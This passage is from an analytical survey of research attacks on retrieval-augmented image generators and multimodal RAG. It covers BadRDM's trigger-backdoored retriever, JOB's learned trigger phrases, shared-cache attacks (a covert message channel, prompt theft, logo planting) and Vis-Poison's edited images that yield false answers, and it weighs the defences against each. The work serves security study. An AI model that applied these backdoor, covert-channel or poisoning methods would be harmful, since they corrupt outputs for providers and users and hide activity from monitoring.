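L_poison = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ S(e, tᵢ′) / (S(e, tᵢ′) + Σⱼ S(vⱼ, tᵢ′)) ]

Here tᵢ′ is the embedding of caption i with the trigger added, and e is the average embedding of the target images. The vⱼ are the embeddings of N other images, including the one that caption i describes. S(a, b) is exp(cos(a, b)/τ). Fang and colleagues set the constant τ to 0.1, so a rise of 0.1 in cosine similarity multiplies S by about 2.7.

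Suppose there is only one other image. Before training, a caption with the trigger might have a similarity of 0.1 to the target and 0.3 to its own picture. The fraction inside the logarithm is then about 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. If training changes the similarities to 0.6 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.993 and the loss falls to 0.007. Lowering the loss therefore moves the caption towards the target and away from the picture the user asked for.

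The rest of the objective preserves normal behaviour. It is the contrastive loss used to train CLIP, which keeps each caption closer to its own picture than to the other pictures in the batch, and each picture closer to its own caption. The attacker minimises

L_normal + λ L_poison

with λ at 0.1 for the first half of training and 0.05 for the second. When Fang and colleagues left out L_normal, the attack success rate barely changed, at 96.7% compared with 96.4%. Ordinary pictures got worse, though. Their distance from real pictures in CLIP's embedding space rose from 3.7 to 6.8.

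Fang and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged, mainly to keep training stable. They ran their experiments on gaming graphics cards, so the attack does not require much computing power.

### Choosing the target images

The attacker controls the generated picture only through the images that the generator receives, so those images have to represent the target clearly. BadRDM chooses them differently for its two tasks.

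In the class task, each prompt names a category from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the attacker wants the generator to produce a different one. The attacker runs a separate classifier on the database's existing pictures of the target category and selects those with the lowest entropy, meaning those it labels most confidently. This gave a success rate of 90.9%, compared with 84.8% for a random batch from the category. Using the average of all the category's pictures gave 75.6%, probably because the average includes many unclear or atypical examples.

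In the text task, prompts are ordinary photo captions and the target is a description, such as a tiger in a forest. The attacker generates many pictures of the target with Stable Diffusion 1.5, keeps the four whose embeddings are closest to the description's, and adds them to the database. The success rate was 96.4%, compared with 82.8% when the attacker used the single picture originally paired with the description.

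### Results

The generator retrieved four images for each prompt. Fang and colleagues tested ten targets in each task. They used a classifier to evaluate the class task and Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, to check whether each picture in the text task matched the target description. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, so lower is better.

| | Class task | Text task |
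|---|---|---|
| Target appears without an attack | 0.25% | 0.54% |
| Three earlier backdoor methods, adapted | 54.1–62.1% | 51.9–68.9% |
| BadRDM | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| FID on ordinary prompts, clean retriever | 20.7 | 22.1 |
| FID on ordinary prompts, BadRDM | 19.1 | 21.6 |

The poisoned retriever slightly improved the pictures generated from ordinary prompts. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the extra training on captioned pictures, which helped the retriever find more relevant images. A developer comparing the poisoned package with a standard one could reasonably prefer the poisoned one.

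The attack also worked with three other kinds of retriever, succeeding 91.0% to 91.9% of the time on the class task. Each experiment ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Fang and colleagues warn that an attacker could produce violent or pornographic pictures this way. The targets they tested were mostly harmless scenes, though the clearest exception was a gun on a table, and they did not filter the output for safety. Their results show that the attacker can control the subject of a picture. A safety filter might still stop the most offensive targets, but it would not be designed to block an advertisement or a misleading picture of an ordinary scene.

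### What the poisoning rate leaves out

In the text task, the attacker adds four pictures to a database of 20 million, a poisoning rate of one in five million. The class task adds none, because it uses pictures already in the database. The attacker also retrains the whole text encoder, so the poisoning rate understates how much of the system was changed. Fang and colleagues ran additional tests on the text task that help separate the effects of the two changes.

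| Retriever | Planted images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 4 | 96.4% |
| Poisoned | 1 | 89.6% |
| Poisoned | 0 | 81.2% |
| Clean | 4 | Not measured; expected to fail |
| Clean | 0 | 0.5% |

The poisoned retriever produced most of the effect without planted images. It had learned to place prompts containing the trigger near the target description, and a database of 20 million pictures already contains some that roughly match it. Planting four more added about 15 percentage points. A clean retriever has not been trained to associate an arbitrary trigger with the planted pictures, so Fang and colleagues expect the attack to fail without the poisoned one.

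The results with larger values of k support the same conclusion. The attack remained effective when the generator retrieved 32 images, at least 28 of which must have come from the ordinary database. Those images probably also resembled the target, because the retriever had moved the query near the target.

BadRDM is therefore mainly an attack through downloaded software. Fang and colleagues call it practical because the attacker needs no access to the generator. This is an advantage over backdoors that require retraining the generator, but the victim still has to install an encoder from an untrusted source. Blattmann and colleagues' original system used a standard public version of CLIP, so a developer can build the same kind of generator without that risk.

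Fang and colleagues defend their threat model by writing that attackers of retrieval systems can commonly manipulate both the retriever and the data. But *Phantom* (2024), one of the papers they cite for this, assumes a weaker attacker, who plants a document in a text-answering system and does not modify the retriever.

### Getting the trigger into a prompt

The installed package has no effect until a prompt contains the trigger. An attacker who types the trigger into the victim's service gets the target picture themselves, which harms nobody else unless they publish it to embarrass the provider. To affect another user, they have to get the trigger into that user's prompt, for example through the plugins or prompt-writing tools that Struppek and colleagues suggested for inserting look-alike letters.

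Fang and colleagues' main trigger was a short meaningless string at the start of the prompt. They describe it inconsistently, giving one string in the main text and two different ones in the appendix, where they say that each appears twice. A user who rereads the prompt would probably notice either version.

They also trained retrievers to respond to common phrases, including references to famous painters' styles. The attack succeeded 97.8% and 98.4% of the time for the two pairs of phrases they tried. Users could type such a phrase by accident, so the attacker would not need access to anyone's prompt.

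A common trigger is easier to discover, however. Suppose one prompt in a thousand contains the phrase and a service handles 100,000 prompts a day. About 100 users a day would ask for different things, and nearly all of them would get the same unrelated subject. Some would complain. A rare trigger is less likely to be noticed this way, but the attacker must then insert it into prompts. Fang and colleagues did not measure how often real users would type any of their triggers or how soon a provider would notice.

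### Defences against a poisoned retriever

Fang and colleagues tested five defences on the text task. Three retrain the retriever to remove the backdoor: ordinary fine-tuning on clean data; CleanCLIP, which adapts fine-tuning to models like CLIP; and unlearning, which is meant to erase the learned association. TextPerturb makes small changes to each prompt to try to disrupt the trigger. UFID varies the prompt and compares the resulting pictures. If the pictures stay very similar, a trigger may be determining the subject.

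| Defence | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts | Match with ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 21.6 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.0% | 18.7 | 0.297 |
| CleanCLIP | 90.3% | 19.2 | 0.297 |
| Unlearning | 90.2% | 22.6 | 0.289 |
| UFID | 40.5% | 21.6 | 0.304 |
| TextPerturb | 96.3% | 26.3 | 0.277 |

UFID was by far the most effective defence, but the attack still succeeded four times in ten. The results don't show how many ordinary prompts UFID would reject. Its two quality scores are identical to those with no defence, which suggests they don't account for false alarms. UFID also has to generate extra pictures to check each request, which could be expensive for a busy service.

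Retraining on clean data helped less. The trigger remained associated with the target, and pictures matched ordinary prompts slightly less well. TextPerturb did almost nothing against the attack and made ordinary pictures noticeably worse.

Fang and colleagues also tried to detect triggered prompts by examining the retriever's internal signals. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean prompts, one method detected 16.4% of triggered prompts and another 21.3%. If ten prompts in 10,000 contained the trigger, the better method would find about two and raise about 500 false alarms.

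Searching the database for unusual pictures did not work either. The method ranked images by their distance from their neighbours, on the theory that planted images would be isolated, but the highest-ranked planted image came 11,940th. This makes sense, because a clear picture of a tiger in a forest is not unusual in a large collection.

The details of that test need checking, though. The 24 ranks reported for four images at six settings take only seven different values, which would be very unlikely by chance. The appendix also gives the database size as 200 million, ten times the figure in the main text.

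A vision-language model could screen the database for harmful pictures, but Fang and colleagues did not test this. An attacker could prevent screening by publishing only the embeddings, which take up less space than images and which people can't interpret by looking at them. Screening would also have limited benefit because the attack still succeeds 81.2% of the time when the retriever is poisoned but the database is clean.

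Replacing the retriever looks more promising. BadRDM leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the database's embeddings should still work with the original CLIP. A victim who knows which version of CLIP the attacker started from could download its text encoder from the original publisher and use it with the same database. Fang and colleagues expect their attack to fail with this combination. The victim would lose the small improvement in ordinary pictures, but would not have to identify the trigger or the target. Replacing the retriever would not protect against an attacker who chooses the trigger to suit a clean retriever, as JOB's attacker does.

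### JOB: learning a trigger for an unchanged retriever

*Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026) introduced JOB ("jointly optimized backdoor"). The attacker can add pictures to the database and send prompts to the generator, but cannot inspect or change the weights of the generator or the retriever. They want a phrase that makes the generator produce the target when added to almost any prompt. As with BadRDM, the attack harms the provider and users whose prompts contain the phrase.

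The "backdoor" in JOB consists of planted pictures and a phrase that makes the retriever return them. JOB adds no hidden behaviour to a model, and the retriever works as its developers intended.

In the JOB experiments, the researchers planted four pictures for each of 15 target classes in a database of 50,000. These 60 pictures make up 0.12% of the database, slightly more than the "fewer than 0.1%" stated in the paper's supplement. For a single target, the rate is 8 × 10⁻⁵, 400 times BadRDM's. The smaller database helps the attack because each planted picture competes with fewer others to be retrieved.

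JOB finds its trigger by reinforcement learning, much as SneakyPrompt finds its rewordings. A small network proposes a five-word phrase, and a program adds it to ordinary prompts and sends them to the generator. The reward is higher when the prompt is close to the planted pictures and when the generated picture resembles them. A smaller reward for fluent English makes the phrase less conspicuous than a meaningless string. The search runs for 1,000 rounds per target, which implies at least 1,000 requests to the victim's system.

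The attacker may know more than "black-box" suggests. According to Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, JOB uses CLIP to select the planted pictures and to measure how close a prompt is to them. The generators in the main tests also retrieve with CLIP. An attacker who didn't know which encoder a generator used would be less able to predict which pictures it would retrieve.

### JOB's results

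The table shows results for the text task, with 20 target descriptions and two methods of running the denoising steps, PLMS and DDIM. It includes the JOB researchers' own test of BadRDM.

| Method and attack | Retrieval succeeded | Target generated | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLMS, no attack | – | – | 65.9% |
| PLMS, BadRDM | 70.1% | 38.2% | 53.1% |
| PLMS, JOB | 74.2% | 52.6% | 63.2% |
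| DDIM, no attack | – | – | 61.8% |
| DDIM, BadRDM | 70.5% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
| DDIM, JOB | 78.1% | 57.4% | 60.4% |

According to Papernotes, the generation rate counts only cases in which retrieval succeeded. If that is correct, JOB produced the target for about 39% of triggered prompts with PLMS (0.742 × 0.526) and 45% with DDIM. These overall rates are high for an attacker who cannot alter the retriever, but well below the 96.4% reported for BadRDM.

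JOB was only modestly better than other ways of finding a trigger. The researchers adapted four methods from attacks on language models, and the best of these had generation rates of 46.9% with PLMS and 49.7% with DDIM. Planting pictures and searching for a trigger phrase therefore works moderately well with several search methods.

Unlike BadRDM's arbitrary strings, the phrases that JOB learned describe the target's appearance without naming it. A user who includes one in a prompt is already asking for some of the target's features, so part of the attack's success may come from the phrase itself rather than the planted pictures. The supplement includes no control test of the same triggers with an unpoisoned database.

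Two simpler triggers, the target's name added to a prompt and an explicit instruction written by GPT-5, neither retrieved the planted pictures nor produced the target. These are single examples with one target, so they are only weak evidence that the planted pictures are necessary.

Retrieving more images weakened JOB, because the additional ones were often irrelevant to the target. BadRDM's altered encoder, by contrast, makes even the unplanted neighbours resemble the target. A provider could use a larger k as a partial defence against JOB, though this would make ordinary pictures somewhat worse if their additional neighbours are also less relevant. The supplement includes no tests of defences. If the provider can find the planted pictures, deleting them should be enough to stop JOB, though not BadRDM.

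### Why the two papers disagree about BadRDM

BadRDM succeeded 96.4% of the time in Fang and colleagues' experiment, but its generation rate was only about 40% in the JOB study. The JOB researchers attribute this to a knowledge conflict, in which the retrieved images show the target but the user's prompt describes something else. The prompt then shifts the generated image back towards the original request.

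Fang and colleagues' results show little sign of such a conflict. They also attacked a version of the generator that receives only the retrieved images, without the prompt. If the user's words were interfering, the attack should have worked better there, but its success rate was 95.5%, almost the same as with the prompt. This is probably because the poisoned encoder changes the prompt's embedding as well as the choice of images, so both lead the generator towards the target. The JOB researchers' supplement does not specify whether they used a clean encoder to pass the prompt to the generator. If they did, the conflict would reappear.

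The JOB study's copy of BadRDM may also have been poor. It reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts by 7 to 13 percentage points, whereas Fang and colleagues found no loss of quality. The JOB study suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the victim connects the retriever to the generator, but it does not show that the original rate was wrong, because the databases and judges also differed.

### Generators that people use today

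The JOB researchers also tested two commercial image generators, Stability AI's service and DALL·E 3. The supplement shows examples of the attack producing its target on both. According to Papernotes, the generation rates were 49.6% for Stability AI's service and 40.3% for DALL·E 3, and the researchers simulated the poisoned databases. They also had to convert retrieved embeddings into captions before using them with the services.

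The researchers apparently built the retrieval system themselves and used a commercial model for the final step. No outsider added anything to a database run by OpenAI or Stability AI in these tests, so they provide little evidence about the providers' own security. The results could still apply to a company that connects its own picture database to a commercial generator.

Neither the BadRDM paper nor the JOB paper reports an attack on a provider's own retrieval system. The evidence on this point is stronger for text, since *Phantom* used a planted document to successfully attack Chat with RTX, a commercial NVIDIA product.

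Unlike the generators in these experiments, ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web for references in its thinking mode. BadRDM would not apply to it, because an outsider cannot replace OpenAI's retriever. JOB's approach fits better, since anyone can publish a picture online. However, the attacker's picture would have to outrank every other relevant page on the web, whereas JOB's planted pictures competed with 50,000 others. The attacker would also need to know how the search ranks its results and how the generator uses them, and someone would still have to enter the trigger.

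An attacker could avoid the last requirement by choosing a subject that people already ask for, such as a company's name, and publishing pictures made to match it. BadRDM and JOB were designed to work with almost any prompt, so their success rates don't indicate how well this narrower attack would work.

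## Attacks on shared caches in image generation services

An attack through a shared cache of partly generated images doesn't need a trigger in the victim's prompt, unlike BadRDM and JOB. Ordinary requests fill the cache, so an attacker can plant an entry just by using the service. That entry can then affect any other user who submits a similar prompt.

*Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Sun, Jie and Liu, 2025) describes three attacks on such a shared cache. The first lets two people exchange secret messages, the second reconstructs other users' prompts, and the third makes a logo appear in other users' pictures. In all three, the attacker has the same access as any other user. They can send prompts, receive pictures and measure how long each one takes, but they don't know which prompts are in the cache.

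### How approximate caching works

Generating an image may take 50 denoising steps. Similar prompts often produce similar results in the early steps, so approximate caching skips some of them. *Approximate Caching for Efficiently Serving Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Agarwal, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique with NIRVANA, a system developed at Adobe Research.

NIRVANA computes the CLIP embedding of each new prompt and finds the cached prompt with the highest cosine similarity. If the similarity is above 0.65 (a hit), it loads a saved state from the earlier generation, and the model finishes the picture using the new prompt. The number of steps skipped depends on the similarity.

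| Similarity to the cached prompt | Steps skipped, out of 50 | Denoising saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 or lower | 0 | 0% |
| Above 0.65 | 5 | 10% |
| Above 0.75 | 10 | 20% |
| Above 0.85 | 15 | 30% |
| Above 0.90 | 20 | 40% |
| Above 0.95 | 25 | 50% |

If no cached prompt is close enough, the request is a miss. The system then generates the image from scratch and stores its intermediate state after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps. Once the cache is full, the system deletes the states that have saved the least computation, judged by how often requests use them and how many steps they let a request skip.

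NIRVANA never skips more than half the steps because the later ones can't change the image enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model settled the layout in roughly the first 20% of steps and the colours by about 40%. It could turn a cached brown horse white when it resumed from step 10, but not from step 15.

On real prompts, 88% of requests hit the cache, and the cache reduced GPU computation by 21%. The average hit therefore skipped about 12 of the 50 steps. In a study with 60 participants, 79% approved of NIRVANA's pictures, compared with 86% for pictures generated from scratch.

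Agarwal and colleagues also found considerable similarity between different users' prompts, which they saw as an opportunity to share a cache. The cache is in effect a retriever whose database consists of other users' requests. *A Survey on Cache Methods in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes other methods, such as DeepCache, that reuse calculations from earlier steps of the same generation, so one user's request does not affect another's picture.

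### What response times and layouts reveal

For a hit, the response time is approximately

T = t_search + t_load + C × (N − K)/N

where C is the time for a full generation, N is the total number of steps and K is the number skipped. Searching takes about a tenth of a second and a full generation several seconds, so the response time mostly depends on K.

Sun, Jie and Liu rebuilt NIRVANA from the published design and ran it on a rented cloud server more than 600 km from their own computer. They tested two open models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, each set to 30 steps. A full generation on an H100 graphics processor took about 9.8 seconds with FLUX and 5.3 seconds with Stable Diffusion 3. Skipping 10% of the steps saved 0.92 and 0.48 seconds respectively, enough to tell a hit from a miss despite network delays. They could also tell larger savings apart, which lets an attacker estimate how similar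 their prompt is to the cached one. For example, under NIRVANA's rules a 20% saving means a similarity between 0.75 and 0.85.

The second signal is layout. Pictures that start from the same cached state tend to share their layout even when their details differ. Sun, Jie and Liu measured this with SSIM, a score for the structural similarity of two images. Pairs from the same state generally scored higher than pairs from different states, and the difference was clearer for FLUX, which settles the layout earlier.

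The timing signal could be much weaker on a busy commercial service. In *Argus*, Agarwal, Mitra and Iqbal (2025) used request logs from a real image service to show that a fixed group of GPUs can fall behind when demand peaks. A queue that adds a second or two at random would hide the 0.92 seconds that a cache hit saves. Repeating the prompt to average out the delays wouldn't help, because after a miss NIRVANA saves the attacker's own prompt and the repeat hits that entry. However, image layout doesn't depend on timing, and Sun, Jie and Liu point out that all three attacks can work from the pictures alone, though with more effort.

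### Sending secret messages

A covert channel carries messages through a system that was not designed for communication. Here, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a list of rare words, each standing for one bit, and on an object to serve as a marker. To send a 1, the sender submits a prompt that contains the rare word and the marker, and to send a 0, the sender submits nothing. The receiver later submits a prompt with the same word but without the marker. If the response is fast and the marker appears in the picture, the receiver records a 1.

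In 100 trials with ten words, the channel was 97.8% accurate with FLUX and 95.8% accurate with Stable Diffusion 3. Timing alone was 94.6% and 90.8% accurate, but its accuracy fell below 60% for some words because ordinary prompts in the cache were similar enough to cause a hit. Checking for the marker removed most of these errors.

At 97.8% accuracy per bit, an eight-bit character arrives intact about 84% of the time (0.978⁸) if errors are independent, so the two parties would need some form of error correction. The channel is also slow. A message of 100 characters has 800 bits, and at 8 to 10 seconds per picture the receiver would need about two hours to read it. The message would also need 800 suitable words, compared with ten in the experiment. The words may not be reusable for some time, because a receiver who reads a 0 usually causes a miss, which adds their own prompt to the cache.

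The channel's main advantage is that the sender and receiver need not be active at the same time. Sun, Jie and Liu replayed 14 million real prompts and found that the sender's entries could last about 44 hours (the paper gives both "over 44" and "up to 44"). The two also exchange no files or pictures, so someone monitoring them would see only two people using an image generator. The attack does little direct harm to other users, but it harms anyone with a reason to prevent the communication, such as a company trying to stop leaks.

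### Reconstructing other users' prompts

A carefully written prompt can have commercial value and may reveal plans that its writer wants to keep private. Earlier methods of stealing prompts inferred them from a published picture, but Sun, Jie and Liu's second attack, CacheExposer, does not need the victim's picture.

A single hit reveals only that the cache contains something at least 0.65 similar to the attacker's prompt. CacheExposer combines many hits, much as a navigator combines several distances to find a position. It first sends probes made from a subject and randomly chosen style terms, and keeps those that return quickly. A small neural network then uses the similarity of the pictures' layouts and of the prompts to group the probes that hit the same cached entry. For each group, the attack searches for an embedding E that minimises

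(1/n) Σᵢ [cos(E, pᵢ) − sᵢ]²

Here pᵢ is the embedding of probe i, and sᵢ is the lowest similarity consistent with the number of steps skipped. This calculation assumes that the attacker knows or can estimate the service's encoder and similarity thresholds. A small language model then turns E into words.

The table compares CacheExposer with simple probing, which uses only response times. The ranges cover both image models and two collections of real prompts, DiffusionDB and Lexica.

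| Measure | Simple probing | CacheExposer |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of prompt embeddings | About 0.67 | 0.75–0.81 |
| Word overlap, from 0 to 1 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Names and other entities recovered | 1–6% | 13–18% |
| CLIP similarity of the pictures | 0.74–0.88 | 0.84–0.95 |

The average prompt similarity was 0.78. Sun, Jie and Liu consider this a successful theft, in line with earlier papers, but any probe that hits the cache already has a similarity above 0.65. The other measures suggest that CacheExposer recovers the general subject and style much better than the wording. It misses more than four in five of the named entities, which limits its use for finding out whom or what a confidential prompt mentions.

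The reconstructed pictures are closer to the originals than the reconstructed prompts are, probably in part because of the cache. When the attacker sends a reconstructed prompt back to the same service, the service may reuse the victim's saved state, which gives the new picture the same layout. With FLUX, even simple probing produced pictures with a CLIP similarity of 0.86 to 0.88. An attacker may therefore be able to get a fairly close copy of the victim's picture without learning much of the prompt.

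Stealing a prompt took a median of 4,385 probes. Sending these to FLUX one at a time would take about 12 hours. The number fell to 874 probes per prompt when a single run recovered 11 prompts. The attacker cannot choose a victim, because the attack recovers whichever prompts the probes happen to hit.

A live cache might make the theft harder than it was in the experiment. Sun, Jie and Liu kept the number of cached entries fixed, reasoning that the attacker only reads from the cache. But in NIRVANA, every miss adds an entry. An attacker who sends thousands of probes would fill part of the cache with their own prompts and could later mistake them for a victim's. Such mistakes matter because adding a single wrongly grouped probe noticeably reduced the quality of the reconstruction. Keeping a record of the probes might help the attacker rule out their own prompts.

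### Planting logos in other users' pictures

The third attack, CachePoison, starts with stolen prompts because they resemble what other users ask for. The attacker adds a logo to a stolen prompt and submits it, so the cache saves a half-finished picture that contains the logo. When another user's prompt hits that entry, the logo may remain in the finished picture.

Adding a logo's description to a prompt also moves its embedding away from the original, so fewer users will hit it. CachePoison therefore looks for an embedding e′ that is close to both the original prompt o and the logo description l, by minimising

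(1 − cos(e′, o))² + (1 − cos(e′, l))²

It then converts the embedding into text. The search supposedly continues until this sum is below 0.0001. That is possible only if the prompt and the logo description already have a similarity of about 0.97. Such a high similarity would be very unusual, so the published description probably leaves out a detail.

The attacker also has to wait for the poisoned prompt to miss the cache, because NIRVANA saves a prompt only after a miss. The poisoned prompt closely resembles the stolen one, so it may produce a hit if the stolen one is still cached. The attacker resubmits the poisoned prompt periodically until a slow response shows that the service has generated an image from scratch and saved the prompt.

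Sun, Jie and Liu tested four well-known logos and two invented ones. They added each logo to the same 50 stolen prompts, making 300 poisoned prompts. They then replayed one million DiffusionDB prompts in their original order and used an image recognition model to look for the logos. The comparison method, direct injection, inserts the logo's description at random into the stolen prompts. The last column below shows the number of visible logos divided by the number of hits.

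| Model and prompts | Method | Hits | Visible logos | Hits with a logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, DiffusionDB | Direct injection | 2,624 | 1,580 | 60.2% |
| FLUX, DiffusionDB | CachePoison | 3,646 | 2,104 | 57.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DiffusionDB | Direct injection | 3,408 | 883 | 25.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DiffusionDB | CachePoison | 4,931 | 1,360 | 27.6% |
| FLUX, Lexica | Direct injection | 1,059 | 744 | 70.3% |
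| FLUX, Lexica | CachePoison | 1,226 | 863 | 70.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, Lexica | Direct injection | 632 | 139 | 22.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, Lexica | CachePoison | 838 | 180 | 21.5% |

With FLUX and DiffusionDB, CachePoison got 39% more hits than direct injection and produced 33% more visible logos, but the share of hits that showed a logo did not improve. CachePoison makes a poisoned prompt more likely to match other people's requests, but whether the logo appears after a hit depends mainly on the image model and the logo. Stable Diffusion 3 often failed to draw a logo even when the prompt asked for it directly.

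The 2,104 logos amount to about 0.2% of the million requests, assuming that all six logos were in the cache during the same replay. If each logo had its own replay, the total would be six million requests and the rate about 0.035%. The results also lack a control showing how often the detector found these logos without an attack, which matters because some users may have asked for one of the brands themselves.

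Even at the higher rate, advertising this way would take many probes. At the median probe count, stealing 50 prompts takes about 219,000 probes, or 104 for each visible logo. At the lowest count in the experiment, it would still take about 21 per logo. An attacker might avoid most of these probes by poisoning prompts from a public collection such as DiffusionDB. Both methods in the table used stolen prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much stealing them helps.

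The attack would be more worrying with more damaging content than a logo, such as a political symbol or an insult. Sun, Jie and Liu did not test this. The service's filters would check the attacker's request first, but they might allow content that is harmless in the attacker's picture and offensive in someone else's.

### What the defences would cost

Sun, Jie and Liu propose three defences but do not test any of them. The first is to choose at random among several similar cached prompts instead of always using the closest. This should make it harder to reach a particular entry, so the covert channel would be less reliable and prompt theft would need more probes. The cache would also save less computation. If the closest match has a similarity of 0.92 and the random choice 0.78, the system skips 10 steps instead of 20. The effect on planted logos is less certain, because the poisoned entry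 would lose some requests for which it was the closest match but gain others for which it wasn't.

Their second proposal is a filter that looks for logos in cached prompts and finished pictures. Every check takes some time, and filtering finished pictures could obstruct users who want a logo. A less disruptive option might be to generate pictures with logos normally but keep them out of the cache, which would lose only the computation saved by reusing them. Neither version would stop an attacker who plants something other than a logo.

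The third proposal is to slow down or block accounts that behave suspiciously. This barely affects ordinary users if false alarms are rare, and it suits prompt theft, which takes thousands of requests. It would work less well against an attacker with many accounts. Short secret messages and a few hundred poisoned prompts would also be hard to distinguish from normal use.

A provider could stop all three attacks by not sharing the cache. NIRVANA's cache saves 21% of GPU computation, so this would increase computation by at most about 27% (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27) and raise the average response time from 6.9 seconds to at most 8.6. Those figures are for a service with no cache. Giving each user a private cache should add less computation, because people often submit similar prompts within a session. Small caches can also be fairly effective. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, a shared 1 GB cache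 saved 12% of computation, compared with 23% for a cache a thousand times larger. They did not test private caches, so the actual increase is unknown. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), which concerns language models, also finds that isolating users gives strong security but loses the savings from reusing other people's requests.

Providers could also delay fast responses until they take as long as a full generation. This would still save computation, but users would lose the extra speed. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) proves a general version of this trade-off for language-model caches: if users cannot detect other people's content at all, only the provider benefits from sharing the cache. A delay would not be enough for image generators, because the layout would still reveal which pictures came from the same cached state.

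A provider could also require a closer match, for example by raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75. Each hit lost this way would have saved only 10% of the denoising. Random probes would hit less often, so theft would take more of them. The effect on logos would probably be smaller, since a logo is least likely to survive when the system skips few steps.

Later research on poisoned caches has mostly concerned language models, where the danger is greater in one respect because the cache may return another user's complete answer without adapting it to the new request. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) introduced an attack that makes a malicious prompt match an unrelated one from another user. *LaCache* (2026) reports a defence that reduced the hit rate of one poisoning attack to zero with little extra delay. The defence protects caches of finished text, so a similar method may not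 work for half-finished images.

### Whether live services are vulnerable

Sun, Jie and Liu attacked only their own copy of NIRVANA and told its developers about the risks. Their results apply to a commercial service only if it shares half-finished pictures between users in a similar way, and public evidence that any service does is limited. Agarwal and colleagues designed NIRVANA to integrate with a production system and tested it on more than six million different prompts from that system. *Reinventing the Cache for Generative AI*, a 2025 talk by Mitra, one of NIRVANA's developers, and the paper on NIRVANA's successor, Argus, also report results on real request data. However, none of these sources states that Adobe runs the cache for its customers, which is different from replaying their past requests.

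Most commercial image generators are proprietary, as *Semantic-Aware Caching for Efficient Image Generation in Edge Computing* (2025) notes, so outsiders can't easily check them. Sun, Jie and Liu also worry that start-ups might copy published designs and open-source code without considering the security risks.

Approximate caching may become less useful as models change. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it helps less when a model needs only a few denoising steps. Long prompts can also make matches rare. In a test of video generation, *CHAI* (2026) filled a small cache with 100 prompts and then ran 1,000 new ones. A version of NIRVANA found a match for only 14.7% of the new prompts and reduced the average time from 12.59 seconds to 12.26.

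CHAI matches individual objects and scenes instead of whole prompts. Its cache hit rate was 52%, and the average time fell to 7.63 seconds. Matching this way could also make poisoning easier, because a planted picture of a common object might match many otherwise unrelated requests. The CHAI experiment measured only speed and quality, so the size of that risk is unknown.

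## False images planted in multimodal knowledge bases

A planted picture can also change a written answer. Many chatbots look up documents and pictures before they answer, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A multimodal RAG system searches a knowledge base of images and text from sources such as encyclopedias, news sites and product listings. A vision-language model then uses the question and the retrieved items to write the answer.

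The attacker usually wants a false answer to a particular question, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation for their own product. They can add entries to the knowledge base, or publish them where the system collects its data. They cannot alter any of the models, unlike the attacker in BadRDM, who supplies the retriever. The attack harms anyone who asks the question, even if it contains no trigger.

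### The retrieval and generation conditions

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, set out two conditions for a planted entry p to work. The retrieval condition for a question q is

sim(q, p) > sim(q, d) for every genuine entry d

where sim is usually the cosine similarity of the embeddings. The generation condition is

M(q, p) = a′

where M is the model that writes the answer and a′ is the attacker's false answer. The first condition is stricter than necessary when the system retrieves several items, because p then only has to be among the top k. The second assumes that the model receives p alone, so another retrieved item could still lead it to the right answer.

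Suppose someone asks what colour the drainpipes are on a certain pub in Chester, and the knowledge base holds three pictures. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

| Stored picture | Similarity to the question | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The pub, edited to have black drainpipes | 0.31 | Black |
| The pub, with its real red drainpipes | 0.30 | Red |
| A different pub in Chester | 0.22 | None |

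With k = 1, the retriever returns the edited picture and the model answers "black". A picture of black drainpipes on an unrelated house would meet the generation condition but probably not the retrieval condition. An unedited copy of the real photograph would be easy to retrieve but would support the right answer.

The question doesn't name a colour, so its embedding does little to favour the real picture over the false one. The difference of 0.01 could just as easily favour the real picture, and the attack would then fail. With k = 2, the model would receive both pictures and have to resolve the contradiction.

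As with JOB, the overall success rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the share of successful retrievals that lead to the attacker's result, here the false answer.

### Vis-Poison: changing one detail in a real picture

*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the source of the pub question, introduced an attack that puts the false evidence only in the image. The attacker adds one picture per question and does not control its caption or any other text. Most earlier attacks put the false answer in text, which a fact-checking tool can read and some systems never pass to the answering model.

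The attacker starts with a real picture that answers the question. Generating a picture from scratch is less reliable, because a model asked for a rare bird may draw a generic bird without the species' distinctive features. A vision-language model plans the smallest edit that would make the false answer correct, an image editor makes the edit, and the vision-language model checks the result. Liang and colleagues ran the whole process on a single gaming graphics card. With one try per question, they produced usable pictures for 4,416 of 6,046 questions, or 73%.

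The attacks targeted two kinds of pipeline. In one, a model writes a caption for every stored image, and the retriever compares the question with the captions. In the other, the retriever compares the question directly with the images in a shared embedding space. In both, the answering model receives only the best-matching image.

A caption pipeline can miss a local edit because captions usually describe the whole scene. A caption for a picture of a rooster is unlikely to mention its toes. But when the answering model is asked how many toes a rooster has, it focuses on the feet, where the attacker made the change.

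The main experiment used 1,260 questions and knowledge bases of 30,000 everyday photographs from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k. It covered four embedding models (one for captions and three for images) and six answering models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranges span the captioning, embedding and answering models.

| Pipeline and photographs | Planted picture retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
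|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 57.2–79.8% | 40.2–58.9% |
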